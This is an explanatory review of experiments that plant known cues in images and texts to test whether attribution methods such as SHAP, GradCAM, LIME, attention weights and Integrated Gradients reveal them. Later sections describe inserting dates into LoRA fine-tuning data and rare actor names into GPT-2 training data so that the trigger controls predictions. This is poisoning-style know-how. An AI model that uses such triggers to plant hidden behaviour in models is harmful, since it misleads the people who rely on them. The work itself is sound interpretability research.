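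Duplicates can do more damage, because if a test image has a copy in the training set with the same new label, a network can memorise that label and repeat it. If a share *d* of the test images have such copies, the ceiling at *r* = 0.5 rises to ½ + *d*/2. With 10% duplicates the ceiling is 55%, so a network at 95% would still have to use the cue. Several X-rays of one patient can act as duplicates if they share a label and the network recognises the patient. Copies labelled by separate coin tosses don't raise the ceiling, because the memorised label is right only half the time.

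The natural content must also not affect which images get the cue, except through its link to the new label. If a white watermark is hard to see on bright X-rays and the researcher discards the images where it doesn't show, bright images will become rarer in the watermarked class. A network could then use brightness to beat the ceiling without the watermark. Zhou and colleagues likewise require that features outside the region carry no information about the cue. Saving the watermarked images with stronger file compression would break this rule, since compression can leave faint traces across the whole picture.

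### Memorised labels and unused cues

Accuracy on the training images, even when perfect, is no evidence that a network relies on the planted cue. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained several standard networks on it. One of these, a small version of the image network Inception, learned 100% of the random training labels but classified only 9.78% of test images correctly, about the rate for guessing. With the true labels and the same training settings, it scored 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images.

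Zhang and colleagues trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories. It reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, although they had not adjusted any settings for the new task. Networks also fitted random labels when random noise replaced the pictures. Common measures against overfitting did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to learn them.

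Zhang and colleagues also prove that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* adjustable weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples, each made up of *d* numbers. For 2,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 155,000 weights, and image networks commonly have millions.

In classical learning theory, training accuracy can be a good guide to accuracy on new data only if the range of functions a model could learn is limited enough for the amount of data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that modern networks can learn so many functions that the theory's guarantees become uninformative. It also argues that newer explanations, which appeal to a preference for simple solutions, lack a theorem connecting that preference to accuracy on new data. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a network learned the watermark, the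 simple solution, because it fitted the training set, but can test this with held-out accuracy. A network that has only memorised its images scores about 50% on freshly relabelled ones, while one that has learned the watermark can score 100%.

A network may also fail to learn a cue that predicts the label perfectly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). It shows, in theory and experiments, that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. For example, a network could rely on an obvious tissue feature that predicts the label correctly 80% of the time instead of a faint watermark that predicts it perfectly. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that a cue that looks obvious to people may not be easy for a network to detect.

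In their main test on bird photographs, they trained 100 networks at *r* = 0.5, each with a cue that predicted the new label perfectly. Only about 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%, and they calculated attribution shares only for those. Some of the others may also have used the cue often, since 80% accuracy would mean at least 60% of a network's predictions followed it. But a network that stayed near 50% may not have used the cue, so a heat map that didn't highlight it might have been correct.

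## Bird photographs relabelled at random

Zhou and colleagues randomly relabelled photographs of birds to imitate a case in which a network does surprisingly well on a hard task and is later found to exploit an artefact in the images. They then checked whether five attribution methods would have revealed the artefact.

### The photographs and the planted cues

To find pairs of species that are hard to tell apart, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on a standard collection of bird photographs and picked the four pairs it confused most. These were Brandt's and pelagic cormorants, long-tailed and pomarine jaegers, common and Forster's terns, and common ravens and fish crows. They downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels. They used 1,000 photographs of each species for training, 100 for validation and 100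 for testing.

A ResNet-34 trained on all eight species with the true labels correctly classified about 58% of the test images. Of the 100 fish crows, it classified only 40 correctly and misclassified 37 as ravens.

The planted-cue experiments used two species at a time, so each network had 2,000 training images and 200 test images. The networks started from random weights. Images with the positive label received one of five cues, and the others stayed as they were.

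| Cue | What it changes | Artefact it imitates | Strengths in the visibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral blur | Blurs everything outside a circle | Camera movement or artistic editing | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Central dimming | Darkens a disc, most strongly at its centre | Time of day or artificial light | 0.1 to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 |
| Striped hue shift | Shifts the colours in a vertical stripe one way, then the other | Errors in converting colour formats | 0.05 to 0.25 on a hue scale from 0 to 1 |
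| Striped noise | Gives random pixels in a vertical stripe random colours | Compression or lost data | 2% to 10% of the stripe's pixels |
| Watermark | Writes "IMG" and four random digits somewhere in a rectangle | A photographer's mark | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

The cue region for the watermark is the whole rectangle. For the blur, it is everything outside the circle, which can be most of the image.

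The five attribution methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients. This version of SHAP compares each image with a set of reference images, and Zhou and colleagues used all 200 test images as that set. They calculated the share of attribution that fell in the cue region for every test image, then averaged it separately for images with and without the cue.

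### Networks that had to use the cue

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at *r* = 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species with a random type of cue. Using species that are hard to tell apart, such as two terns, made the scenario more realistic but did not affect the highest achievable accuracy, because the labels were assigned at random.

The paper does not explain why 30% of the networks did not exceed 95% accuracy. Some cues may have been too faint, or some networks may have memorised their training images instead of learning the cue.

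In a later experiment, all 20 networks at *r* = 0.5 passed 95%. If each had had a 70% chance of passing, the probability of this would be less than one in a thousand, so the two experiments probably differed in some setting that affected how easily networks learned the cue, such as the strength of the cue.

Because the researchers left the failed networks out of the attribution results, the methods faced only cues that networks had managed to learn.

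No method consistently gave the cue region close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP did best, giving it 69% on average. The region covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random heat map would have given it about 40%. With SHAP, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it.

That contrast might be enough to make someone look at the right area. But SHAP's results varied greatly with the type of cue, and someone looking for an unknown artefact cannot know in advance whether SHAP handles that type well.

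### Why a missing watermark is harder to show

The attribution methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts the negative class by default unless it detects a watermark.

Gradients reveal little about such a default. Suppose part of the network outputs 0 unless a patch of the image looks enough like lettering. On an image without a watermark, it outputs 0 everywhere, and a tiny change to any one pixel leaves it at 0. The gradient through this part is therefore zero, even though adding a whole watermark would reverse the prediction.

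LIME can blank out a watermark and record the effect, but blanking out patches of an unmarked image never creates one. SHAP may have an advantage with unmarked images because it compared them with reference images, about half of which contained the watermark.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, demonstrate the difficulty with a network small enough to read its weights. It sorted images of scattered coloured pixels by whether they included a green one. Red and blue pixels raised the score for "no green", and green pixels lowered it. For an image without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels raised the score, but they appeared in both classes, so they could not explain why the network chose one class over the other.

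Hesse and colleagues found the missing information by explaining the "no green" score on an image that did contain a green pixel, which gave that pixel a negative attribution. The equivalent for the birds would be to explain the "no watermark" score on a watermarked photograph. The bird heat maps instead explained the class the network predicted, so their weakness on unmarked images may come partly from the choice of score and image.

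How much the results differ between images with and without the cue also depends on the method. In a simpler test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a white square in the corner with automobiles. The peak of a saliency map fell inside the square's area for 96% of marked images and 56% of unmarked ones. For GradCAM, the figures were 100% and 92%. The square was always in the same place, though, unlike the bird watermarks.

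### Shares during training

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the attribution share at several points in each network's training, expecting it to rise with test accuracy. SHAP on watermarks came closest to this pattern. For other combinations of method and cue, the rise was slight or noisy, and they concluded that the methods had failed to detect the network's growing reliance on the cue.

The network's reliance on the cue must have grown, since higher accuracy at *r* = 0.5 requires more predictions to follow the cue. But the cue's share of attribution need not grow with it, because the share measures how attribution is divided, not how much the cue affects the output. A network that used only the watermark but often misclassified it could have 75% accuracy and a correct share of 100%. A flat line is therefore a fault only if natural content had more influence on the network early in training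 than later. That is plausible, since networks can memorise random labels, but the experiment did not measure it.

Two newer studies varied how much models relied on a cue by changing how often it appeared in training. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) used a watermark in pictures of horses and zebras, and ranked 12 image segments by attribution. With watermarks on 25% of the images, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, and it improved only to 1.5 at the highest rate. Over the same range, the watermark's effect on accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, so the ranking revealed the cue early but could barely distinguish slight reliance from total reliance.

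*Hide and Seek* (2026) introduces and tests a method that scores recognisable concepts instead of pixels. It measures a network's reliance on a cue as the difference in accuracy between images without the cue and images with it. On two photograph collections, the method's scores had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 with this difference, while none of three versions of an older concept method tracked it reliably on both. The networks were trained with the original labels.

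### Faint and obvious cues

To study cue visibility, Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 networks at *r* = 0.5, with 20 for each type of cue. Each group of five networks had the same cue region but different cue strengths, such as watermarks in five font sizes. If a network relies on the watermark, the font size should not affect the share.

SHAP's share for watermarks rose with font size, but no other combination showed a consistent rise. No method handled faint cues reliably. These cues concerned the researchers most, because people need heat maps most for artefacts they would not notice themselves.

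These results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the accuracy of these 100 networks. Some networks may not have learned the faintest cues, in which case a low share would be correct. SHAP's rise could also partly reflect how conspicuous the text was. In *Feature salience* (2026), five attribution methods gave high importance to a visible watermark even when the network had trained on data in which the watermark had no predictive value.

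### Keeping some of the original labels

In the last experiment, the species could again help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks, four for each combination of the five cues and six label-keeping rates from 0.5 to 1.0. Two of the four were trained on similar species and two on distinct ones, such as common terns and fish crows. All 120 scored above 95%.

When *r* is above 0.5, a network can use both the cue and the bird, so there is no single correct share. The researchers derived a minimum from the Shapley value by treating the cue region and the rest of the image as two players and accuracy as what they earn together. Suppose *r* = 0.8 and the network is always right. With neither player, it is right half the time. The players can then join in two orders:

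- If the cue joins first, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, and the natural content adds nothing.
- If the natural content joins first, accuracy rises to at most 80%, the accuracy ceiling, and the cue adds at least 20 points.

The cue's average contribution is at least (50 + 20)/2 = 35 points. The total to divide is 50 points, so the cue's share is at least 70%, and the natural content gets at most 30%. For a perfect network, the general minimum is 1.5 − *r*. For a network with accuracy *p*, it is

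(2*p* − *r* − 0.5)/(2*p* − 1),

which is 67% at *r* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.95.

For watermarks, SHAP's share fell clearly as *r* rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images with the watermark. The other cues showed no such trend, even with SHAP, and results did not clearly differ between similar and distinct species. Zhou and colleagues found it concerning that many heat maps were inconsistent with the Shapley axioms.

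Their way of calculating accuracy from one player alone weakens this conclusion. They assume that the network gives the same prediction for two images that agree on the available features, rather than blacking out the rest of the image. They then compare its prediction for one image with the label of the other.

Any two watermarked images have the same label, so a perfect network counts as fully accurate with the watermark alone, even if it has never used it. At *r* = 1.0, the watermark would still have to receive half the credit in a network that classified every bird by its plumage. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is counter-intuitive for accuracy with the watermark alone to equal full accuracy, and leave open whether the calculation is reasonable.

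The same definition gives an exact value for the natural content. If one photograph is relabelled twice at *r* = 0.8, the two labels agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect network's prediction equals one of these labels, so its accuracy with the natural content alone is 68%, below the 80% used for the minimum, and the cue's share is 82%. Both values hold for every perfect network, however much it uses the bird.

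| Label-keeping rate *r* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for the cue, 1.5 − *r* (%) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Exact share under the same definition (%) | 100 | 98 | 92 | 82 | 68 | 50 |

The exact values are the same for both kinds of pair, because two relabellings of a photograph agree equally often whichever bird it shows. It is therefore not evidence against the heat maps that they show no difference either. The researchers had expected the cue to get a lower share with distinct species, because a network can make better use of birds that are easy to tell apart.

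The heat maps also measure a different quantity from the Shapley calculation. The Shapley calculation divides average accuracy between two large blocks of features, while the attribution share adds up the absolute scores of individual pixels for one prediction. A method could therefore satisfy the Shapley axioms for individual predictions and still fall below 1.5 − *r*. The results at *r* = 0.5 are more informative because the network's accuracy is enough to show that it uses the cue, without the Shapley value.

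### Whether a share near 1 is a fair demand

Even at *r* = 0.5, a share near 1 requires both reliance on the cue and scores of almost zero everywhere else, because small scores add up over the 50,176 pixels of a bird photograph. Suppose the cue region covers 10% of the image and an average pixel outside it scores a twentieth as much as one inside. The region would stand out plainly, but its share would be only 69%. If the region covered 40% of the image, the same scores would give it a share of 93%. Expecting a share near 1 for regions of any size is therefore a much stricter test for small cues.

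Hesse and colleagues added a coloured patch to every benign image in a set of skin photographs and to none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images was right 99% of the time on new images with the same pattern. When the researchers put the patches on the malignant images instead, its accuracy fell to 2%, so it was relying on the patch almost every time. Yet the patch's attribution share was only 40% on the original pattern and 47% on the reversed one. A share below one half therefore did not mean that the network relied mainly on the skin.

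Another problem with GradCAM is that its maps are coarse. According to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), the layer it uses typically has a grid of only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for a 224-pixel image. Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map cannot sharply outline a line of small text.

Information about a cue can also move away from its original position as it passes through the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replaced a network's internal activations at the cue's position with those from a matching image without the cue. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the output, but in most images it stopped working partway through the network, typically at 57% to 66% of its depth. They found this in both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches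 and lets them exchange information. A late-layer heat map could therefore correctly show where the network holds the information and still highlight the wrong part of the photograph.

So a low share can come from misplaced scores, faint noise across the image or the way a network spreads information. Any of these can mislead someone looking for an artefact, but they need different remedies. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before developers apply their chosen method to the real network. The developers train a network that must use a known cue, then check that the method highlights that cue.

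### Newer networks and methods

The bird scores cover one network design and five methods as they stood in 2021. Later studies have used parts of the test on newer networks, but they used different data and measures, so their results do not update those scores.

In the closest study, Domeniconi and colleagues pasted filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not predict the label and random relabelling was unnecessary. Four networks, including the transformer Swin-Tiny, reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then compared heat maps from ten attribution methods with the exact outline of the shape.

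They used the comparison to judge other evaluation scores and do not report each attribution method's results. Average Drop, a widely used score that measures how much confidence falls when only the highlighted parts remain, agreed least with the known answer. Their target is also narrower than the cue region Zhou and colleagues define. A shape could appear almost anywhere, so the full cue region would cover most of the image and make the share inside it nearly useless.

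Other recent work applies similar measures without a planted cue. *DAVE* (2026) introduces an attribution method for vision transformers and measures the fraction of attribution that falls inside a box around the labelled object in ordinary photographs. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer, and checks them against object outlines. It finds that GradCAM-type methods are less robust on transformers in which every patch can use information from every other patch. But outlines and boxes only mark where the object is, which may not be the part of the image the network used.

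## Reviews whose label is carried by articles or inserted tokens

A planted cue in text can be a whole word, so its boundaries are exact and a coarse heat map cannot blur them. Zhou and colleagues used planted words in beer reviews to test attention weights and rationale models, and relabelled every review at random. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues relabelled only a sixth of their examples. Their networks could therefore learn the original task as well as the cue, so high accuracy alone does not prove that a network used the cue.

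### Every article changed to match the label

Zhou and colleagues split 12,000 reviews from the BeerAdvocate website into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They gave each review a positive or negative label at random. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative.

The cue region is all the articles, including those that already matched the label. Articles made up 7.9% of the words.

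The network turns each word into 200 numbers. An LSTM, a type of network that passes information from word to word, then processes the review in both directions and produces a 400-number summary of each word in its context. The network scores each summary, converts the scores into attention weights, and adds up the summaries in proportion to their weights. A final layer classifies the review from this weighted sum.

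The network classified more than 97% of test reviews correctly. Since the labels were random, a true accuracy of 97% means that at least 94% of its predictions followed the articles. If attention weights measured each word's importance, nearly all the weight should have been on articles. The articles received 8.6%, barely more than the 7.9% they would get if every word had equal weight. In the reviews the paper plots, the articles either did not stand out or stood out only from their immediate neighbours.

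The network's design probably explains this. Attention applies to the summaries, and because the LSTM reads in both directions, the summary for "hops" can record that the review uses "the". If every summary recorded this, the network could weight them all equally and still be right every time. A high weight on "hops" could then correctly show where the network picked up the information without showing which word it came from, which is what people want to know when they see the weights drawn over a review.

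### Articles that match the label in only half of the review

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether attention would fall on words that look like the cue but predict nothing. They split each review at its midpoint. In one dataset, the articles in the first half matched the label, while those in the second half all became "a" or all became "the", regardless of the label. In another dataset, the articles in the second half matched the label, and those in the first half did not depend on it.

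Networks again passed 97% on both datasets. On the first, the network attended only to the articles that matched the label, so attention appeared to identify the predictive words. The researchers then trained each of their three networks ten more times. The table gives each group's percentage of the words, then the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of attention it received over all 11 runs.

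| Where articles match the label | Group of words | Share of the words (%) | Mean attention (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | Matching articles | 7.9 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| | All other words | 92.1 | 89.7 | 2.4 |
| First half only | Matching articles | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.7 |
| | Other articles | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| | All other words | 92.1 | 78.2 | 24.7 |
| Second half only | Matching articles | 3.8 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
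| | Other articles | 4.1 | 12.6 | – |
| | All other words | 92.1 | 75.4 | 16.7 |

The standard deviation of 25.7 is larger than the mean of 15.9, which suggests one run was very different from the rest. One network at about 93% and ten at about 8% would give almost exactly these figures, and the first run fits the higher value. If the researchers had stopped after that run, they would have drawn the opposite conclusion about attention on this dataset.

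When the cue was in the second half, articles' share of the weight was about three times their share of the words. This was equally true of articles that matched the label and articles that did not, so the weights distinguished articles from other words but did not identify which articles mattered.

### One article is enough

All the matching articles in a review are the same word, so a network can classify the review from just one of them. High accuracy therefore proves that the network relies on the articles as a group, but not that it uses any particular one. The share of attribution that the group should receive stays the same, because the network still has to get its information from an article. However, an explanation that lists only one of eight articles could be complete.

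This matters for rationale models, which classify a review from the words a selector picks. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. One uses reinforcement learning, in which the selector tries different choices and learns from the classifier's performance. The other, continuous relaxation, replaces the yes-or-no choice of each word with a smooth approximation that allows ordinary gradient training.

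Designers usually train both versions to select short, unbroken passages. Because the articles were scattered through the reviews, Zhou and colleagues dropped the preference for unbroken passages. They also set a target for the fraction of words to select and penalised the model in proportion to the difference between the fraction it selected and that target.

A model could select every article by selecting the whole review, so the researchers measured both precision, the fraction of selected words that are articles, and recall, the fraction of articles selected. The best possible values depend on the target share of words to select. Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so a model that selects 7% of the words can reach 100% precision but at most 89% recall. If it selects 15%, it can reach 100% recall but at most 53% precision.

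All the models passed 97% accuracy with targets from 7% to 15%, and nearly all came close to the best possible precision and recall. The exception was the continuous version at the 7% target, which tended to select the first few words of every review. Its selections still included some articles, and one per review is enough for the classifier. Zhou and colleagues consider a rationale misleading if it contains no articles, but they also want it to include as many as possible.

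On the half-review datasets, with targets from 3% to 9%, the models selected almost only articles. However, the reinforcement learning version in particular missed some matching articles and selected others from the wrong half. Zhou and colleagues consider this worse than selecting ordinary words, because a reader would conclude that the irrelevant articles influenced the prediction. They suggest that the known difficulty of this kind of training may be the cause.

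The selector reads the whole review, so it could also pass on the label through its choice of tokens, for example commas in positive reviews and nouns in negative ones. The rationale would then not show the real reason for the prediction. Zhou and colleagues mention this type of problem but did not find it in their experiments.

### Relabelled examples mixed with ordinary ones

Bastings and colleagues wanted networks that still had to do a real task. They kept all the original examples and labels and enlarged each dataset by 20% with synthetic examples. For each one, they copied a text from the original data, chose a label at random and inserted special tokens that indicated that label. The tokens did not occur in the original data, so no original example could contradict the rule linking tokens to labels.

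They used three types of cue:

- **Single token:** the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 gives the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token cues imitate shortcuts that depend on several words. Networks trained on film reviews, for example, learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means little by itself. For the two-token cues, Bastings and colleagues also inserted only one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged. A network that predicted the label from one token alone would then make mistakes in training.

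The original data were short extracts from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. For each combination of dataset and cue, the researchers trained an LSTM and BERT, a widely used language model already trained on a large amount of text.

Overall accuracy on data like this is a poor measure of how much a network relies on the cue. Suppose a network classifies 93% of ordinary texts correctly but has learned nothing about the cue. It will be right on about half of the synthetic examples, so its accuracy on the whole mixture will be about 86%. Learning the cue perfectly would raise this to only 94%. The researchers therefore tested the cue separately.

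### What the two checks establish

In the first check, the network should score close to 100% on a fully synthetic test set. The lowest of the 18 scores was 99.7%, and most were 100%. In the second check, a network trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on the same test set, and all of these networks scored 50%.

The first check applies the accuracy ceiling to the synthetic examples alone. A network that ignores the tokens has an expected accuracy of only 50% on these examples, so one that scores 99.7% must follow the tokens in at least 99.4% of them. This score doesn't measure how the network classifies ordinary reviews.

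The second check is less informative. The labels of the synthetic examples were random, so a network that has never learned how the tokens map to labels should score about 50%, whatever else it has learned. The check would catch a mistake in building the data, such as labels that still followed the original sentiment.

Neither check shows that a network needs both tokens of a two-token cue. The synthetic test examples always contain the full cue, and the ordinary test texts contain no special tokens. A network that relied on #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would therefore pass both checks. Its errors would appear only on texts with just one of the two tokens, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on those separately. Training makes this behaviour less likely, but if it occurred, an attribution method that ranked only one token highly would be correct and yet receive only half the score.

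The networks also still needed the natural content for the ordinary texts, so the words of a review can deserve some attribution even when the tokens determine the prediction. Bastings and colleagues require only that the cue tokens rank above all the other words, but even this may be too strict. Suppose a token adds 5 points towards the predicted label, one word adds 7 and another subtracts 9. The total is 3, and reversing the token's effect would change it to −7, so the token determines the prediction even though one of the words adds more points.

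The researchers also built test sets in which the cue always contradicted the original label, expecting this to make it even clearer that the tokens should rank at the top. A BERT network that ignored the tokens and judged SST2 texts with its usual 93.1% accuracy would score only 6.9% on such a set. However, the results were very similar.

Networks that learned the cue had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary texts as networks trained on the original data. On SST2, average accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower for both BERT and the LSTM. On the other two collections, it was 0.2 points lower for BERT and unchanged for the LSTM. If the researchers had relabelled all the data at *r* = 0.5, the networks could not have learned the original task.

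### Which methods ranked the tokens highest

Bastings and colleagues measured precision as the fraction of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. They used the top token for single-token cues and the top two for the others. They also recorded how far down the ranking one must go to find the whole cue.

Besides the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LIME, they tested "gradient times input", which multiplies each of the numbers representing a token by its gradient and adds up the products. The plain gradient also has to be combined into one score per token, because each token is represented by hundreds of numbers and has a gradient for each. This can be done by taking the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, or by averaging the gradients, which lets positive and negative values cancel out.

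The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three collections, in per cent. The Integrated Gradients baseline replaces words with BERT's mask token or the LSTM's "unknown word" token. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 37–100 | 50–56 | 99 | 87–100 |
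| Gradient, mean | 25–59 | 20–60 | 41 | 38–45 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 35–92 | 29–59 | 31–58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 71–88 | 70–99 | 47–71 |
| LIME | 100 | 66–85 | 98–100 | 59–88 |

The L2 norm of the gradient was easily the best choice for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one token of a pair. Taking the mean instead of the norm gave very poor results for BERT, although both start from the same gradients. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which carry information past its layers.

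Success on the simplest cue did not reliably predict success on the others. Gradient times input had perfect precision for the LSTM with single tokens. With a token in context in the long IMDB reviews, its precision was 35%, and finding both tokens required going an average of 212 places down its ranking, compared with 161 for a random ranking.

Precision also depended on the methods' settings. For BERT and single tokens in IMDB, the precision of Integrated Gradients was 99% with the mask token as the baseline, 59% with zeros and 28% with the padding token. Increasing the number of steps between the baseline and the input from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. For LIME with BERT, increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 raised precision on single tokens in the Wikipedia comments from 67% to 98%.

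The high precision scores for BERT are consistent with the low attribution shares that Zhou and colleagues found on bird photographs, because precision depends on how tokens rank, not on their share of the total attribution. If one token in a 200-token review scores ten times as much as each of the others, precision is 100%, but the token's attribution share is about 5%. For someone looking for a suspicious word, the ranking is more useful.

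All these figures come from one training run per network. The attention weights in the beer experiments changed greatly between runs, so some of the smaller differences between methods might disappear with retraining.

### Data staining

A researcher can also leave the texts alone and change only the labels. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, picked two words at random and found every training review that contained both. They gave all of these reviews the label that had been less common among them and left all other labels unchanged. In the paper's illustration, every review that mentions cotton candy becomes positive, including one that complains about it.

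They did this with film, phone and book reviews, and trained five types of classifier, from decision trees to a simple neural network. Each classifier had to agree with the new rule on at least 90% of the held-out reviews that contained both words, and the average agreement was 95%.

An accurate classifier of the original sentiment would agree with the rule on fewer than half of these reviews, because the new label was originally the less common one. A classifier with 90% accuracy has therefore learned something that distinguishes these reviews from the others, though not necessarily the two chosen words. If reviews of cotton candy usually mention a fairground, the classifier could use "fairground". Random relabelling prevents this, but here the new label is a fixed function of the text, so there is no accuracy ceiling to compare with.

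Sippy and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend averaging over many randomly chosen pairs of words. For two words that always occur together, they calculate a 25% chance that one run unfairly favours one explanation method over another. The chance that this happens in all of *n* runs is 1/4^*n*, which is below 0.1% for the five runs they used in each setting.

Averaging makes the comparison fair, but it can still hide a real difference between methods. Suppose the classifier uses one of the two inseparable words, and the researcher chooses one of them at random for the rule. A perfectly faithful method reports the word the classifier used, which matches the rule half the time. A method that picks one of the two words at random also matches half the time, so the two methods get the same average score however many runs there are.

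In the experiments, the simplest method usually did best. It removes words one at a time, choosing whichever changes the prediction most, and it generally matched or beat LIME and SHAP except on decision trees. This surprised Sippy and colleagues, because the method ignores interactions between words and the rule depended on two words together. But removing either word stops the rule from applying, so a deletion method can easily detect it. The beer reviews would be much harder, because deleting one article leaves others that give the same answer. The researchers warn that their type of rule may favour the simple method.

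Bastings and colleagues criticise data staining because it gives no strong guarantee that the chosen words were the classifier's most important evidence. They also object that the study tested only one type of deep network and no gradient methods. They wrongly claim that it covered only single-token cues. Its main experiments used pairs of words, because single words had not revealed clear differences between the methods.

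Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, borrowed the name for a different construction that kept the labels and changed the texts. They used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. In one version, they put "Indeed," before the second sentence if the label was "entailment" and "Though," before it otherwise. In two more versions, they marked the other labels in the same way.

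The method under test explains why a network predicted one label rather than a particular alternative. It hides each word in turn and measures how the balance between the two labels shifts. Jacovi and colleagues hid the prefix in 10% of the training examples so that the network would be familiar with such sentences.

The prefix should rank first if either of the two labels being compared is the marked one, and should not rank first if neither is. The method got this right in 96.1% to 98.45% of cases, depending on the marked label. The second requirement is a useful test for false alarms, which isn't possible with only two labels, as in the beer reviews, because the cue is then relevant to every comparison.

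The networks scored above 97%, compared with 90.1% for a network trained on the ordinary sentences. Because the labels were unchanged, a network could achieve this gain by using the prefix for only about 7% of examples and the sentences for the rest. Hiding the prefix gives better evidence of reliance, since it shows what happens when only the cue is removed. But the explanation method also works by hiding words, so the experiment doesn't provide an independent measure of reliance to compare the method with.

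### Dates and names planted for language models

Two 2025 tests of language models also kept the original labels and measured reliance on the cue by changing it. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) adapted models to classification tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They inserted a single date into every training text of one class, then put a date into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

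A model trained on data with the date only in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the 25,000 test texts to class 0. A model trained with the date only in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model split the texts 14,003 to 10,997. The date controlled nearly every prediction, even in texts whose content pointed to the other class.

In other experiments, including one on a 24-billion-parameter model, the researchers inserted dates into half of the positive film reviews, lengthening each of those reviews by 10%. They then compared accuracy on test reviews that followed the same pattern with accuracy on test reviews that had no dates. The large model's accuracy was 12.3 percentage points higher with the dates.

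This gap shows that the dates affected the model, but a model can rely on the dates and still show a small gap. If it classifies 96% of the reviews correctly without the dates, adding them can raise its accuracy by at most 4 points. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was below 1 point. Putting the dates into reviews of the wrong class, as in the single-date test, would show whether this model relied on them.

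Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, describe earlier tests with planted words, including the one by Bastings and colleagues, as extreme cases, and use a much rarer cue. In extracts from film reviews, they replaced actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 24,862 reviews, of which 0.3% contained these names.

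With the original names, the model classified 77% of test reviews correctly. When Eshuijs and colleagues inserted the name of the actor associated with the opposite label, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review altered this way. When they appeared in 0.1%, a name that matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

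The swap was needed to detect this, because a cue in 0.3% of reviews can change ordinary held-out accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues also introduced an attribution method based on attention. It finds the attention heads that push the output towards one label, then scores each word by multiplying the attention weight by the amount of label information the head would take from that word's position. This corrects one weakness of raw attention weights, which ignore the content of the information at each position. But that information may still have come from other words, as with "hops" in the beer reviews. The researchers acknowledge that a full stop could get a high score because it has accumulated information from the whole sentence.

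They compared the scores of a planted name with those of a random name in the same 1,000 positive reviews. Their method and LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method also left a wider gap between the scores and needed one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

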